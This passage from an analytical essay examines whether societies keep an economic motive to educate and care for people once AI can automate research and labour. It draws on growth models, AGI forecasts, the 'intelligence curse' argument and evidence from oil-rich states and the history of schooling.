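The size of the effect is easiest to see with round numbers. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. At the lower figure, 8 billion people come to 8 × 10^25. If machines can do everything and people earn only what it would cost to replace them, labour's share of income can't be higher than the human share of all computation:

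| Total machine compute, operations a second | Human share of all computation |
|---|---|
| 10^21 | over 99.99% |
| 8 × 10^25 | 50% |
| 10^28 | 0.8% |

The first row is Restrepo's figure for the world's computers, which is based on an estimate from early 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the capacity of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that pace, compute would grow from the first row to the second in nine and a half years and reach the third four years later. The higher figure for the brain would add about four years to each date. None of this is a forecast of wages, because an operation on a chip may do more or less useful work than one in a brain, and the ceiling applies only once machines can do all the work.

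For premise 4, the comparison should cover only researchers. The world has fewer than 10 million of them, and together their brains perform about 10^23 operations a second. If research is fully automated and 10^25 operations a second of compute go to science, human scientists supply about 1% of research effort. Quadrupling their number then raises total effort by 3% and, under the cube-root rule, eventually raises the stock of ideas by 1%. When only people could do research, the same quadrupling would have eventually raised the stock by 59%.

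Human researchers would still be useful in that world, and hiring one might be a bargain. But someone who cared only about progress would have almost no reason to pay for twenty years of schooling to train one. Restrepo observes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the world he describes, "we would not be missed."

### Whether compute will grow that much

In *Discussion* (2025), the economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian respond to Restrepo that compute may not keep growing as he assumes. For ordinary processors, the amount of computing a dollar buys grew 48% a year in 1994–2004 but only 8% a year in 2008–2013. AI chips have done better but face the same physical limits. If chips stop getting cheaper, ten times as much compute will cost ten times as much money. If compute grew 35% a year instead of 3.3-fold, it would take about 38 years to go from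 10^21 to 8 × 10^25, long enough for today's schoolchildren to have most of a career.

Better algorithms can make up for some of the missing chips. According to figures that Thompson and colleagues reproduce, algorithmic improvements between 2014 and 2023 helped language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware gave a 45-fold gain. Algorithms have theoretical limits too, but nobody knows how close AI algorithms are to theirs.

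Machines may also be able to do a job long before it is worth using them. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already handle. Even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year, people would remain cheaper for some of them for decades. Researchers are expensive, though, so laboratories have more reason than most employers to automate.

Another of their points weakens premise 4. They note that people want to watch human athletes, so machines could never fully replace them. But they add that growth doesn't require machines to do everything, only enough of the work for output to keep rising without limit. Lasting demand for human footballers therefore doesn't make human inventors any scarcer.

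Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI, because otherwise some of them could set up a zone without AI and work as before. Thompson and colleagues reply that he compares a fully automated economy with one that has no automation, whereas people live in a partly automated one. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed models of full automation, conclude that wages could rise or fall, depending partly on natural resources. The zone without AI would need land and energy, and might have to outbid the machines' owners for them.

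### Why people might never drop out

Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, doubts that research will ever be fully automated. In a column published in the Taipei Times, he disputes the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be humanity's last invention.

He argues that invention is a chain, only as strong as its weakest link. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold. Likewise, a drug designed by a machine helps no one until somebody has run the trials, manufactured it and got it approved. This is another version of Benjamin Jones's bottleneck argument, and it is a good reason to expect automation in medicine to remain partial for a long time. It is a less convincing reason to think machines could never do the remaining work, some of which, such as approving drugs, is not research.

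Frey also says that AI would have to outperform people who use AI, which is harder than outperforming people who don't. In 2023, seven years after a computer beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, researchers showed that an amateur could reliably beat the best Go programs by steering them into unusual positions. Machines and people have different weaknesses, so a team of both may do better than either alone. But it took only a few people to find the weakness in the Go programs, so the example supports keeping some human researchers but gives little reason to educate many more.

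His third argument is that much useful knowledge isn't written down. Engineers from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union travelled to see Henry Ford's factories because they couldn't learn from blueprints how the work was organised. A machine that has read everything still lacks what people know from practice and have never recorded. Frey expects privacy law and workers' reluctance to be watched to stop companies from recording it all. Unlike the Go example, this argument is a reason to value large numbers of people, because such knowledge is spread among everyone who does the work.

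Machines could also gain practical knowledge by running laboratories and factories themselves. Frey and Restrepo disagree mainly about whether this will happen. If it does, nothing in Frey's column contradicts Restrepo's account of what follows.

### AI research that speeds itself up

The disagreement may matter soonest in AI research itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan et al., 2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which builds still better systems. If the loop is strong enough, AI capabilities can accelerate without any more human researchers.

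Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how strong this feedback loop is. In recent years, AI research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have each roughly tripled annually. A tripling of efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points alone would have to produce the next tripling of research effort, or roughly 15% more effective research for each point.

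The actual figure seems to be lower. Engineers at Anthropic reported in spring 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the effect on productivity was close to zero. A fourfold increase over 16 points is compound growth of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, which would make the true figure lower still, but they also think it is rising and could pass the threshold soon.

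Other models differ on how quickly a strong loop would take effect. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a second loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research, with only 5% automation elsewhere, leads to explosive growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this growth if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives a reason to expect a slower start. A million AI researchers working at once may not achieve what fewer could over a longer time, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

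People may stop being the scarcest input to AI research even without full automation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training AI models, half its share of costs in research generally. If chips for experiments are the main shortage, additional researchers would mostly spend their time waiting for them. Premise 4 can therefore fail either because machines replace people or because something else becomes scarcer.

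Cunningham and colleagues expect that an acceleration would probably be narrow at first. AI could improve very quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as writing software and proving theorems, but much more slowly at running clinical trials. The instrumental case would then become much weaker in AI research and mathematics, but it could get stronger in medicine. Suppose machines do 90% of the tasks in a medical field with C at 100, and an acceleration in software makes them a hundred times cheaper at those tasks without letting them do any new ones. In Benjamin Jones's model, the labour share rises from 53% to 92% and stays high until machines can do the rest.

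## Other benefits of a capable population when AI does the inventing

Schools and clinics also produce nurses, managers and voters, very few of whom would ever invent anything. So a capable population might still benefit everyone after AI takes over most research. It might adopt inventions faster, steer research towards more people's problems, keep a check on AI systems, and supply researchers if automation is slower than expected. Any of these benefits would broaden the instrumental case for investing in everyone, but some need only a small part of the population, and some would end once machines could do all the work.

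### Putting inventions to use

An invention adds nothing to output until someone uses it. American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* attributes about 0.2 percentage points of that to private firms' research and about as much again to publicly funded research, which together make up roughly a fifth of the growth. It attributes about half to capital deepening (more machines and buildings per worker) and much of the rest to better management, practice on the job and the spread of know-how between firms.

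If this is right, premise 1 is weaker than it looks, because most progress doesn't depend directly on research effort. Charles Jones's breakdown of American growth attributed about half of it to the rising number of researchers. The two estimates differ mainly in how they treat productivity growth with no identified cause. Bloom, Jones and their co-authors attribute all of it to research. Epoch AI calls that assumption unsupported, because productivity varies between places and periods for many other reasons.

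Epoch AI's estimate that research accounts for a fifth of growth is probably too low. Firms bought more machines partly because researchers had invented better ones. In the standard growth model, if labour's share of output is 0.6, as Epoch AI assumes, each point of growth from better ideas eventually brings another two-thirds of a point through extra investment. That would raise research's share to about a third. The estimate also leaves out foreign research, which Americans use all the time. But even if research's share were a third, much of the progress would still come from people who never invent anything.

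In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which AI transforms society will depend more on how people and organisations change than on those improvements. In medicine, for example, they ask how regulators could speed up drug trials, perhaps with more of the testing done in computer simulations.

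A few hundred able officials could probably rewrite the rules for drug trials, but using the new drugs well takes nurses and pharmacists in every town. Adopting new inventions therefore gives a reason to educate a large part of the workforce, far more people than research needs. It gives little reason to pay for retired people's medical care, such as hip replacements.

This benefit would probably not outlast the full automation of research either. Epoch AI judged that only 6 of the 14 tasks it examined in a medical scientist's job require only abstract reasoning. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. Machines that could do all 14 could also do most ordinary jobs, including the ones through which new ideas spread. Americans spend about twenty times as much on labour in general as on labour for research, so automating ordinary work would save more money.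 Epoch AI therefore expects machines to take over much of that work before they take over research completely. The proofs of 2026 suggest that mathematics may be an exception, but they aren't evidence about research that requires laboratory work.

Some of the obstacles that Kapoor and colleagues describe could remain even when AI does the inventing, because laws and professional rules can keep people in charge of work that machines do better. But these obstacles are a reason to invest in people only if the investment would reduce them. For example, if a drug has to wait for a committee that meets twice a year, educating the members better may not make the committee meet more often.

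### Choosing what to invent

Josephine Cochrane patented a dishwashing machine in 1886 because she wanted to protect her fine china and was tired of washing it by hand. Inventors often work on problems they have had themselves, so a society that keeps some groups out of inventing may neglect those groups' problems.

Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) studied American biomedical patents filed between 1976 and 2010 and found that all-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to focus on women's health. Koning wrote in *Too few women get to invent*, an article in The Conversation, that if men and women had been equally represented, there would have been about 6,500 more inventions focused on women, an increase of 12%. The increase is smaller than 35% because the men's teams also produced many such inventions.

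The pattern extends to ordinary products. *Social Push and the Direction of Innovation* (Einiö, Feng and Jaravel, 2023) found that women account for 54% of the time spent on phone apps from start-ups. Their share is 9 percentage points higher when all the founders are women than when all are men. People from richer families tend to go into industries that sell to richer customers.

Once AI does the inventing, the important choice is what it works on, and some of these results suggest that the people who make such choices have a strong influence. Among makers of household goods, having only female founders was associated with a 4.7-point higher share of sales to households headed by women, compared with 2.7 points for having only female patent inventors. Einiö and colleagues suggest that founders set a company's vision and inventors carry it out. The link with phone users was even stronger,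 at 16 points, for the investors who decided which companies to fund.

But the evidence for a stronger effect among people who set goals is weak. The differences between these estimates are within the margin of error, and the figures for founders and inventors of household goods come from different sets of firms. Across Finnish industries, the order is reversed. Women who held patents worked in industries where women's share of sales was 4.8 points higher, compared with 3.0 points for women who ran businesses.

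Studies of people who influence research without doing any are more convincing. In *Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research*, Truffa and Wong (2025) studied 76 all-male American universities that began to admit women between 1960 and 1990. Publications on gender-related subjects then rose by 44%, and much of the increase came from men already on the staff who changed what they studied.

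In Finland, Einiö and colleagues compared people who took the same course at the same school in different years. Men who had more female classmates later chose industries with slightly more female customers. Entrepreneurs from richer families who had studied with poorer classmates were more likely to sell necessities, and they did not earn less as a result. The effects on any one person were small. *Social Exposure, Innovator-Consumer Homophily, and Inequality* (Einiö, Feng and Jaravel, 2025) estimates that differences in whom people study with explain about a quarter of the link between inventors' sex and the sex of their customers. So people who set goals for AI would probably choose somewhat different ones if they had studied with a wider range of people.

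AI systems can already choose some research questions. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), people gave agents a research area in a sentence or two and left the rest to them. In five runs the agents chose social and environmental questions, and they tended to favor ones with good public data. Before the researchers changed one sentence of its instructions, the same model had chosen to study computer caches and document retrieval. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) gives another reason not to assume that a model will pick the goals people would have picked.

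The human contribution can therefore be decisive even when it is tiny. A few people could write that sentence for everyone, provided they knew what everyone needed. A woman with endometriosis, a painful condition that doctors often misdiagnose, can describe her symptoms without a degree. The need for people to direct research is a strong reason to listen to a wide range of them, but a weaker reason to educate them all.

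*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) considers whether an AI that understood human values perfectly could choose research questions in place of people. It answers that people partly form their values by deliberating about them, so there is no finished set of values for the AI to find. It also concedes that human direction can be biased, slow or captured by narrow interests. If deliberation does shape people's values, directing research remains a human job after full automation, and there is more reason to give everyone the schooling to take part.

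Einiö and colleagues also estimate that removing the barriers that keep women from inventing would raise long-run growth from 2% to 3.4% a year. Their model extends Romer's, so it assumes that research doesn't get harder as ideas accumulate. The finding that different people invent for different customers doesn't depend on that assumption.

### Checking and voting

As AI does more work, people who can tell whether it was done properly may become scarce. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that automating a task gets cheaper as computing does, while checking the result still takes human time and experience. Firms then have an incentive to use unchecked work, because they keep the profit while others bear part of the risk.

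Catalini and colleagues also expect fewer people to be able to check AI's work. People become experts by spending years on routine junior work, which AI is taking over, and senior experts are turning what they know into training data for their replacements. Having one AI check another may give false confidence if both tend to miss the same errors.

This is a good reason to pay for training that firms would otherwise cut, but mainly training for specialists. A bus driver can't audit a bank's accounts or find the flaw in a drug trial, however good her schooling. And in some fields, machines can do most of the checking, as proof checkers do in mathematics.

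If a town votes on whether the AI that manages its hospital's waiting list should give priority to younger patients, the result will apply to all residents, however they voted, so each has a selfish reason to want the others to understand the question. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that trade-offs between values need democratic approval, which no technical system can supply, however capable it is. Yet *AI Literacy* (2026) finds that frameworks for teaching people about AI give the least attention to taking part in its governance, which includes knowing how the law regulates AI and how to influence it.

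AI might make voters better or worse at such decisions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey in which 58% of experts thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions over the next twenty years. Only 37% of the public agreed, and 39% thought it would make people worse. The experts specialized in AI, not in how people make decisions. If AI does make people worse at difficult decisions, teaching children to reason without it will become more valuable.

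Of these benefits to others, better voting comes closest to requiring that everyone be educated. This benefit could also last after full automation, as long as votes still decided something. But its practical value would fall as AI became more trustworthy. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* itself predicts that AI aligned with the public good would need less oversight. Someone who cared only about good decisions might then prefer to let fewer people vote or leave more decisions to AI. Better voting is therefore a reason to educate everyone mainly for people who already think everyone should have a say.

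### Insurance against slow automation

If a government stopped educating future researchers because it expected AI to replace them, and AI then fell short, the country would need decades to train new ones. Schooling could be worth paying for as insurance, even if full automation were the most likely outcome.

The value of that insurance depends on when artificial general intelligence arrives. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) to forecast that date. It defined artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

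The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Multiplying the experts' median answers gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, which makes it less likely than not by then.

A child aged five in 2026 will be thirty in 2051. Suppose she invents at a steady rate from thirty to sixty-five. Her average age when inventing would be about 47, which is also the average age of American patent inventors in Einiö and colleagues' data. Suppose too that her inventions keep the value they would have had without AI until machines can do all research, and are worth nothing afterwards. The table shows the expected return in invention, as a share of what it would be without AI, for her and for a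 graduate student who is twenty-five in 2026 and also starts inventing at thirty.

| When machines can do all research | Child aged 5 in 2026 | Graduate student aged 25 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 0% | 23% |
| 2047 | 0% | 46% |
| 2050 | 0% | 54% |
| 2065 | 40% | 97% |
| 2086 or later, or never | 100% | 100% |
| Average over the experts' forecasts | 40% | 64% |

The last row uses the survey's dates as dates for the full automation of research. It assigns a 20% probability to each of the periods ending in 2039, 2050, 2065 and 2100, spread evenly within each period, and the remaining 20% to later dates or never.

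Averaged over all the forecast dates for full automation, the child's schooling keeps 40% of its return in invention, all of it from cases in which full automation comes after 2051. A planner who looked only at the median date would conclude that she will never invent anything useful. If every forecast date were ten years earlier, the averages would fall to 32% for her and 51% for the graduate student.

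AI therefore reduces the return on early schooling more than the return on graduate training. Davison and colleagues' estimates implied that one extra patent took 35 to 80 years of ordinary schooling in total. If 40% of the return remained, a patent would take roughly 90 to 200 years. The Finnish figure of 17 to 25 years of university study would rise to between 25 and 40. The comparison is crude, partly because the American laws kept teenagers, not five-year-olds, in school.

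But early schooling is harder to postpone. The child can decide in 2046 whether to start a doctorate, with twenty more years of evidence about AI. She will have that choice only if she learns to read and do arithmetic long before then. If AI looked likely to disappoint, a government could quickly pay for more doctorates, but making up for a generation's missing primary education would take much longer.

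The dates could easily be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes an earlier survey, which found that AI had improved on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected. In the 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts also answered months before AI solved the invariant subspace problem.

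Other evidence suggests later dates. Kapoor and colleagues had experts review papers that AI agents had produced in open-ended research, and the experts clearly rejected them. Kapoor's team sees a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with easily checked answers and on more open ones. The institute's definition also leaves out physical work, so people could still be running laboratory experiments long after a system meets it.

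Keeping human researchers as insurance doesn't require investing in everyone. Only one or two people per thousand worldwide do research, so a country could keep a reserve of researchers by educating a fraction of its children well. It would have to guess which children to choose, and the evidence on how well anyone can predict this is mixed. Once machines could clearly do all research, the reserve would protect only against their later failure.

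### Whether human capital always pays

Pablo Peña, an economist at the University of Chicago, argues in *The Human Edge* (2025) that no such calculation is needed, because the case for investing in human capital, meaning people's skills and knowledge, is strong whatever happens with AI. If superintelligent machines were hostile, human capital would be the only way to fight back. If they were peaceful, they might resemble the large organisations people already work for, which have far more brainpower than any individual but still pay for what individuals know. Some people might also set up communities without AI, which would depend on their members' skills.

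None of these scenarios supports the claim very well. In a war with machines, skills would be valuable only if they could change the outcome. Another year of school for everybody would make little difference against far superior machines, and in a close contest computer security experts would probably help more than general education. Large organisations pay people because they need their work, but in Restrepo's model of full automation a person's wage can't exceed the cost of the compute that would replace her. Communities without AI would need their members' skills, but that is a reason to invest only in the people who would live there, and there might be few of them.

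Peña's argument about the present has also become less convincing. He holds that AI mostly recombines what people have already recorded, so it will stop improving much unless they keep producing new knowledge. He points out that a language model trained on everything written before 1939 could not have produced the Beatles' song "Yesterday", but no person alive in 1939 could have predicted it either. The value of human songwriters depends on whether a model could write a different song that people liked as much. In mathematics, AI systems have already produced proofs that no human had found.

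"Human capital" also covers skills with very different prospects. *Training for Obsolescence* (2025) models a planner who divides pupils' time between two skills and values each at its current wage. AI makes one of the skills easier to teach, so the planner teaches more of it as AI improves. If AI can also do the work that requires it, pupils will spend more time learning something employers no longer need. A school could make this mistake by using an excellent AI tutor to teach routine programming.

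Peña is more convincing about self-control. AI can write someone a perfect exercise plan, but she still has to do the exercise. That would remain true if machines did all the paid work, and the better their advice became, the more she would gain from being able to follow it. Nearly everyone could use more self-control, so this is a reason to invest in everyone that full automation wouldn't remove. But most of the benefit goes to the person who exercises. Her neighbours might pay slightly less for her medical care, but otherwise her health gives them a reason to invest in her only if they care about her.

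## Whether governments and firms keep investing in people they do not need

Until now governments and firms have usually had a selfish motive to invest in people. They needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and healthy, educated people made better ones. As AI takes over more of the work, that motive could fade.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine think the motive will disappear unless societies act to keep it. Their 2025 series of essays, *The Intelligence Curse*, takes its name from the resource curse, the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to end up with bad governments and poor citizens. Their argument makes three claims:

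- Powerful actors, meaning states, companies and other large organisations, invest in ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can threaten a leader's hold on power, by voting or by revolting.
- AI that can replace human labour will bring in the money without them. It will also make revolts easier to detect and put down.
- Other motives, such as custom or kindness, are too weak to fill the gap in the long run.

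If this is right, powerful actors will by default stop paying for schools, roads and help for the unemployed. Drago and Laine accept the common reply that parents will always want human teachers, but doubt that anyone with money will have a reason to fund the school. In an economy like the one Restrepo describes, where labour's share of income tends to zero, the state would get its revenue from taxes on the companies that own the machines.

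Firms would probably stop investing in people they don't need sooner than governments would. Silicon Valley companies gave programmers free meals and did their laundry because the programmers could easily leave for a competitor. A company that has no use for programmers has no reason to offer these perks, and programmers can't vote out its directors as voters can a government. Companies would still want customers for a while, but people without wages buy less, and a firm that sells electricity to data centres may lose few sales as a result.

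The claim that other motives are too weak is the hardest to support, and Drago and Laine rely mainly on history. Bronze weapons were so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers had them, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men. Power then spread more widely, and economic inequality fell. On this account, states that ignored such changes lost to states that adapted, so rulers had little choice about how much ordinary people mattered. AI would be more like bronze if only a few organisations could afford to run it, and more like iron if anyone could run it.

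*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone wants to neglect the public. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because neither can function without human labour. A government can't treat its citizens too badly if its soldiers are their sons and daughters, because soldiers can refuse orders. People rarely notice this protection because no society has ever been without it.

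In the intelligence curse, the people in charge do well and everyone else suffers. Kulveit and colleagues think the people in charge could lose control too. A company director who insists on understanding every decision will fall behind a rival who leaves them to AI, and the same goes for a general or a minister. Each could act sensibly and still help create a world that nobody would have chosen.

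"Anticipatory disinvestment" occurs when people and firms stop developing a skill as soon as they expect machines to take it over. Governments could likewise lose the motive to fund schools long before schooling stops being useful. A finance ministry that expected full automation by 2050 might cut spending on schooling for today's five-year-olds, even though that schooling could still be worth funding if automation came later.

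*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people were still needed for a tenth of all work, that work could remain valuable enough to tax, and governments would still want people who could do it. The argument about motive therefore depends on full automation almost as much as the argument about human inventors does.

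### What rulers do with oil money

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its revenue from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people. Such governments have less to gain from an educated population. No government has yet had AI that could replace its taxpayers, so the record of rentier states is the best available test of the intelligence curse.

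That record varies enormously. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, according to *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023). Each had been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. Yet in Oman child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The comparison is a little unfair, because Oman was exporting oil by the late 1960s and Equatorial Guinea's production took off only in the 1990s. But by 2010 Equatorial Guinea had been rich in oil for well over a decade.

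Oman's government once spent little on its people. In 1968, when oil revenue was already coming in, Sultan Said's budget gave 75% to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He told British diplomats that they had lost India because they had educated its people. Meanwhile, a left-wing rebellion was gaining ground in the south. Its supporters complained mainly that the country stayed poor while its oil income grew.

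In July 1970, after a second group of rebels had begun attacks in the north, Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British support. Qaboos and the British thought development would prevent a revolution. The number of schoolchildren rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by the end of the year.

Eibl and Hertog then looked for the same pattern around the world since 1950. They compared oil-rich countries where a mass movement had threatened to take over the central government with similar countries that had faced no such threat. Over the fifteen years after the threat began, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in the threatened countries. Separatist movements had no consistent effect, perhaps because better schools don't satisfy people who want their own state. Threats also did not consistently improve welfare in countries without much oil, whose rulers had less money to spend.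 The rulers who spent more on welfare also became more repressive.

This is good evidence for the view that autocrats look after people when they fear them. It is also discouraging, since AI could remove that fear. Drago and Laine expect governments to use AI to spot nearly every serious threat, and think cheap autonomous drones could make armed revolt hopeless.

They also predict that a regime that has bought off its people may later go back to repression alone. So far this has not happened in Oman, where the government had defeated the southern rebels by 1976 and still provides generous services. Eibl and Hertog suggest that withdrawing welfare is risky because it gives opponents a cause to organize around. If so, the services depend on rulers continuing to fear organized opposition, even when there is none.

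Fear of losing power doesn't always lead rulers to invest in their people, either. *When Does Oil Harm Child Mortality?* found that among non-democracies, oil did the most harm to children's survival where leaders had short time horizons. Such leaders tended to spend the money on supporters who could keep them in office. Rulers may be more likely to build clinics when they fear the public than when they fear their own generals, whom they can buy off directly.

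### Schools in resource-rich countries

Studies disagree about whether resource wealth harms or helps education. *Natural resources, education, and economic development* (2001) found that secondary enrolment and public spending on education were both lower in countries where natural resources made up more of the national wealth. Stijns, in *Natural Resource Abundance and Human Capital Accumulation*, used data on 102 countries from 1970 to 1999 and found that mineral wealth increased education.

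*The Resource Curse Exorcised* (Smith, 2013) studied 17 countries that became rich in resources only after 1950. This avoids a common problem with studying countries that have depended on mining for centuries, where bad schools may be a result of colonial rule rather than mining. In the newly rich countries, income per person rose by about 36% relative to countries that stayed poor in resources. Education improved and infant mortality fell, mostly in the developing countries, but progress towards democracy stalled.

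Much of the disagreement is about what to compare oil-rich countries with. If oil doubles a country's income and enrolment rises by a third, its children are better off than they would have been without oil. But its schools will look neglected beside those of a country that became just as rich through skilled manufacturing. Studies that control for income make the second comparison. Eibl and Hertog consider it misleading, because oil caused much of the income these studies adjust for.

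Both comparisons are relevant to the intelligence curse. If rulers with oil provide less schooling than they can afford, that is evidence that they have little motive to educate people. But Drago and Laine also fear that most people would end up unable to support themselves, and the countries Smith studied generally moved away from that outcome.

Oil may be too mild a comparison for AI, though. It adds to a country's income without making bricklayers and accountants redundant, so people can still earn a living if the government ignores them. AI that could do every job would raise government revenue while taking away people's wages.

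The kind of spending also seems to change. Endrikat (2017) found that the combination of autocracy and resource dependence is associated with lower spending on education. The study found weaker signs of higher spending on social protection, and no sign of higher military spending. One would expect this pattern from rulers who want their subjects to be content but don't need them to be skilled. Such a government might keep paying people an allowance long after it had stopped teaching their children difficult subjects.

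### Whether democracies are safer

The most hopeful evidence Drago and Laine find in the history of oil-rich countries is that strong democracies seem to escape the resource curse. Other researchers doubt that oil harms democracy at all. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that relying more on resources didn't make them more authoritarian. In many versions of their analysis, it seemed to make them more democratic.

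Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that this was true only until the 1970s. After 1980, countries with little or no oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of countries that produced at least $100 worth per person. With the threshold at $500, the difference was fivefold. Foreign companies had kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries until the 1970s, when governments took over the industry or forced better terms.

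If that explains the change, the important question is who gets the money. Most of the profit from AI now goes to private companies. A government could tax that profit heavily to support people who had lost their jobs, but it would then have an income that didn't depend on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues likewise argue that redistribution by the state protects people from the market by making them more dependent on the state. Leaving the money with the companies would hardly be safer for people who had no wages.

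There is little evidence that established democracies can withstand this. Drago and Laine cite *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019), which compares each of 12 developing countries with a weighted mix of other countries that had been about equally democratic. After oil discoveries, democracy scores ended up 8% lower on average than in the comparison. Only two of the 12 countries, India and Colombia, had been highly democratic beforehand, and neither showed a clear change.

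Two countries are a small sample, and India wasn't a typical oil state. Resources brought in only about 2% of its national income in the years before oil discoveries peaked, so its government could not have managed without other revenue. India was also compared with a weighted mix of countries that was about half Japan and two-fifths Costa Rica. The event studied was the peak itself, after which new finds became rarer. Masi and Ricciuti expected rulers to cling to power as the oil ran short, whereas AI is more likely to become abundant.

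Norway was not in their sample, but it is the most encouraging case. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian, and the country ranks near the top of the world for living standards. Long before it found oil, it had an honest civil service and an active press, and it had been a stable democracy since 1905. Drago and Laine quote Steinar Holden, an economist who advised Norway's finance ministry, as saying that it is hard to know how far other countries could copy Norway.

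Oil supplies only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, so the state still needs most of its people to work. Norway shows that a democracy can share an enormous windfall fairly under that condition, but nobody knows how it would treat its people if it didn't need their work.

### Why states built schools in the first place

If governments educated everyone only because they needed everyone, they might stop when the need ends. Drago and Laine think industrial states needed an educated workforce. Kulveit and colleagues treat universal schooling as a response to the state's broader dependence on its citizens. Researchers have proposed at least three things states might have needed people for.

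In *Das Human-Kapital* (2006), Oded Galor and Omer Moav argued that industrialists came to support public schools because new technology made skilled workers more profitable. They found that members of Parliament from areas with more skill-intensive industry were more likely to support England's Education Act of 1902. This is good evidence about England, but Prussia made school compulsory for all children in 1763, well before it had much industry.

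Agustina Paglayan thinks rulers expanded primary schooling because they wanted obedience. In *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), she found that countries in Europe and Latin America tended to do so after civil wars. After a revolt in Chile in 1859, the government expanded primary schooling in the provinces that had rebelled, with lessons meant to make another revolt less likely.

In *Education and Military Rivalry* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Xavier Jaravel, Torsten Persson and Dorothée Rouzet studied about 150 years of European data and post-war data from many more countries. They found that states invested more in education when they faced a military threat. France, for example, made primary schooling free and compulsory in the early 1880s, about a decade after losing a war to Prussia.

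All three motives are selfish and may have operated at once, so this history broadly supports the first claim of the intelligence curse. But AI would affect each motive differently. The industrial motive would last until machines could do skilled work, and the military motive until wars no longer depended on large numbers of educated people. A government could want obedient citizens for much longer than it wanted productive ones. It might then keep its schools open but teach very little worth knowing, or it might close them if surveillance were a cheaper way to keep people obedient.

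Such needs don't determine policy on their own. In Oman, Sultan Said thought schools would encourage the rebels he faced, but his son, who faced the same rebels, thought schools would defeat them.

Democracy doesn't seem to have been the main cause of mass schooling either. In an earlier study covering two centuries, Paglayan found that becoming a democracy had little effect on primary enrolment on average, largely because most children in most of these countries were already in school by then. Aghion and his co-authors found that democracies invested less in education than other states, though their investment responded more strongly to military threats.

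However, an institution can survive for a different reason than the one it was founded for. Otto von Bismarck introduced old-age pensions in Germany in 1889, partly to draw workers away from socialism. Germany still pays pensions, though few of its politicians now fear a socialist revolution.

### Pensioners

Pensions are also the best evidence against the intelligence curse, because rich democracies spend heavily on people who have stopped working. In 2023 the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, spent 9.4% of GDP on programmes for older people and survivors such as widows. This figure, from the OECD's *Pensions at a Glance 2025*, includes long-term care. It is about a fifth of all government spending and has been broadly stable since 2015.

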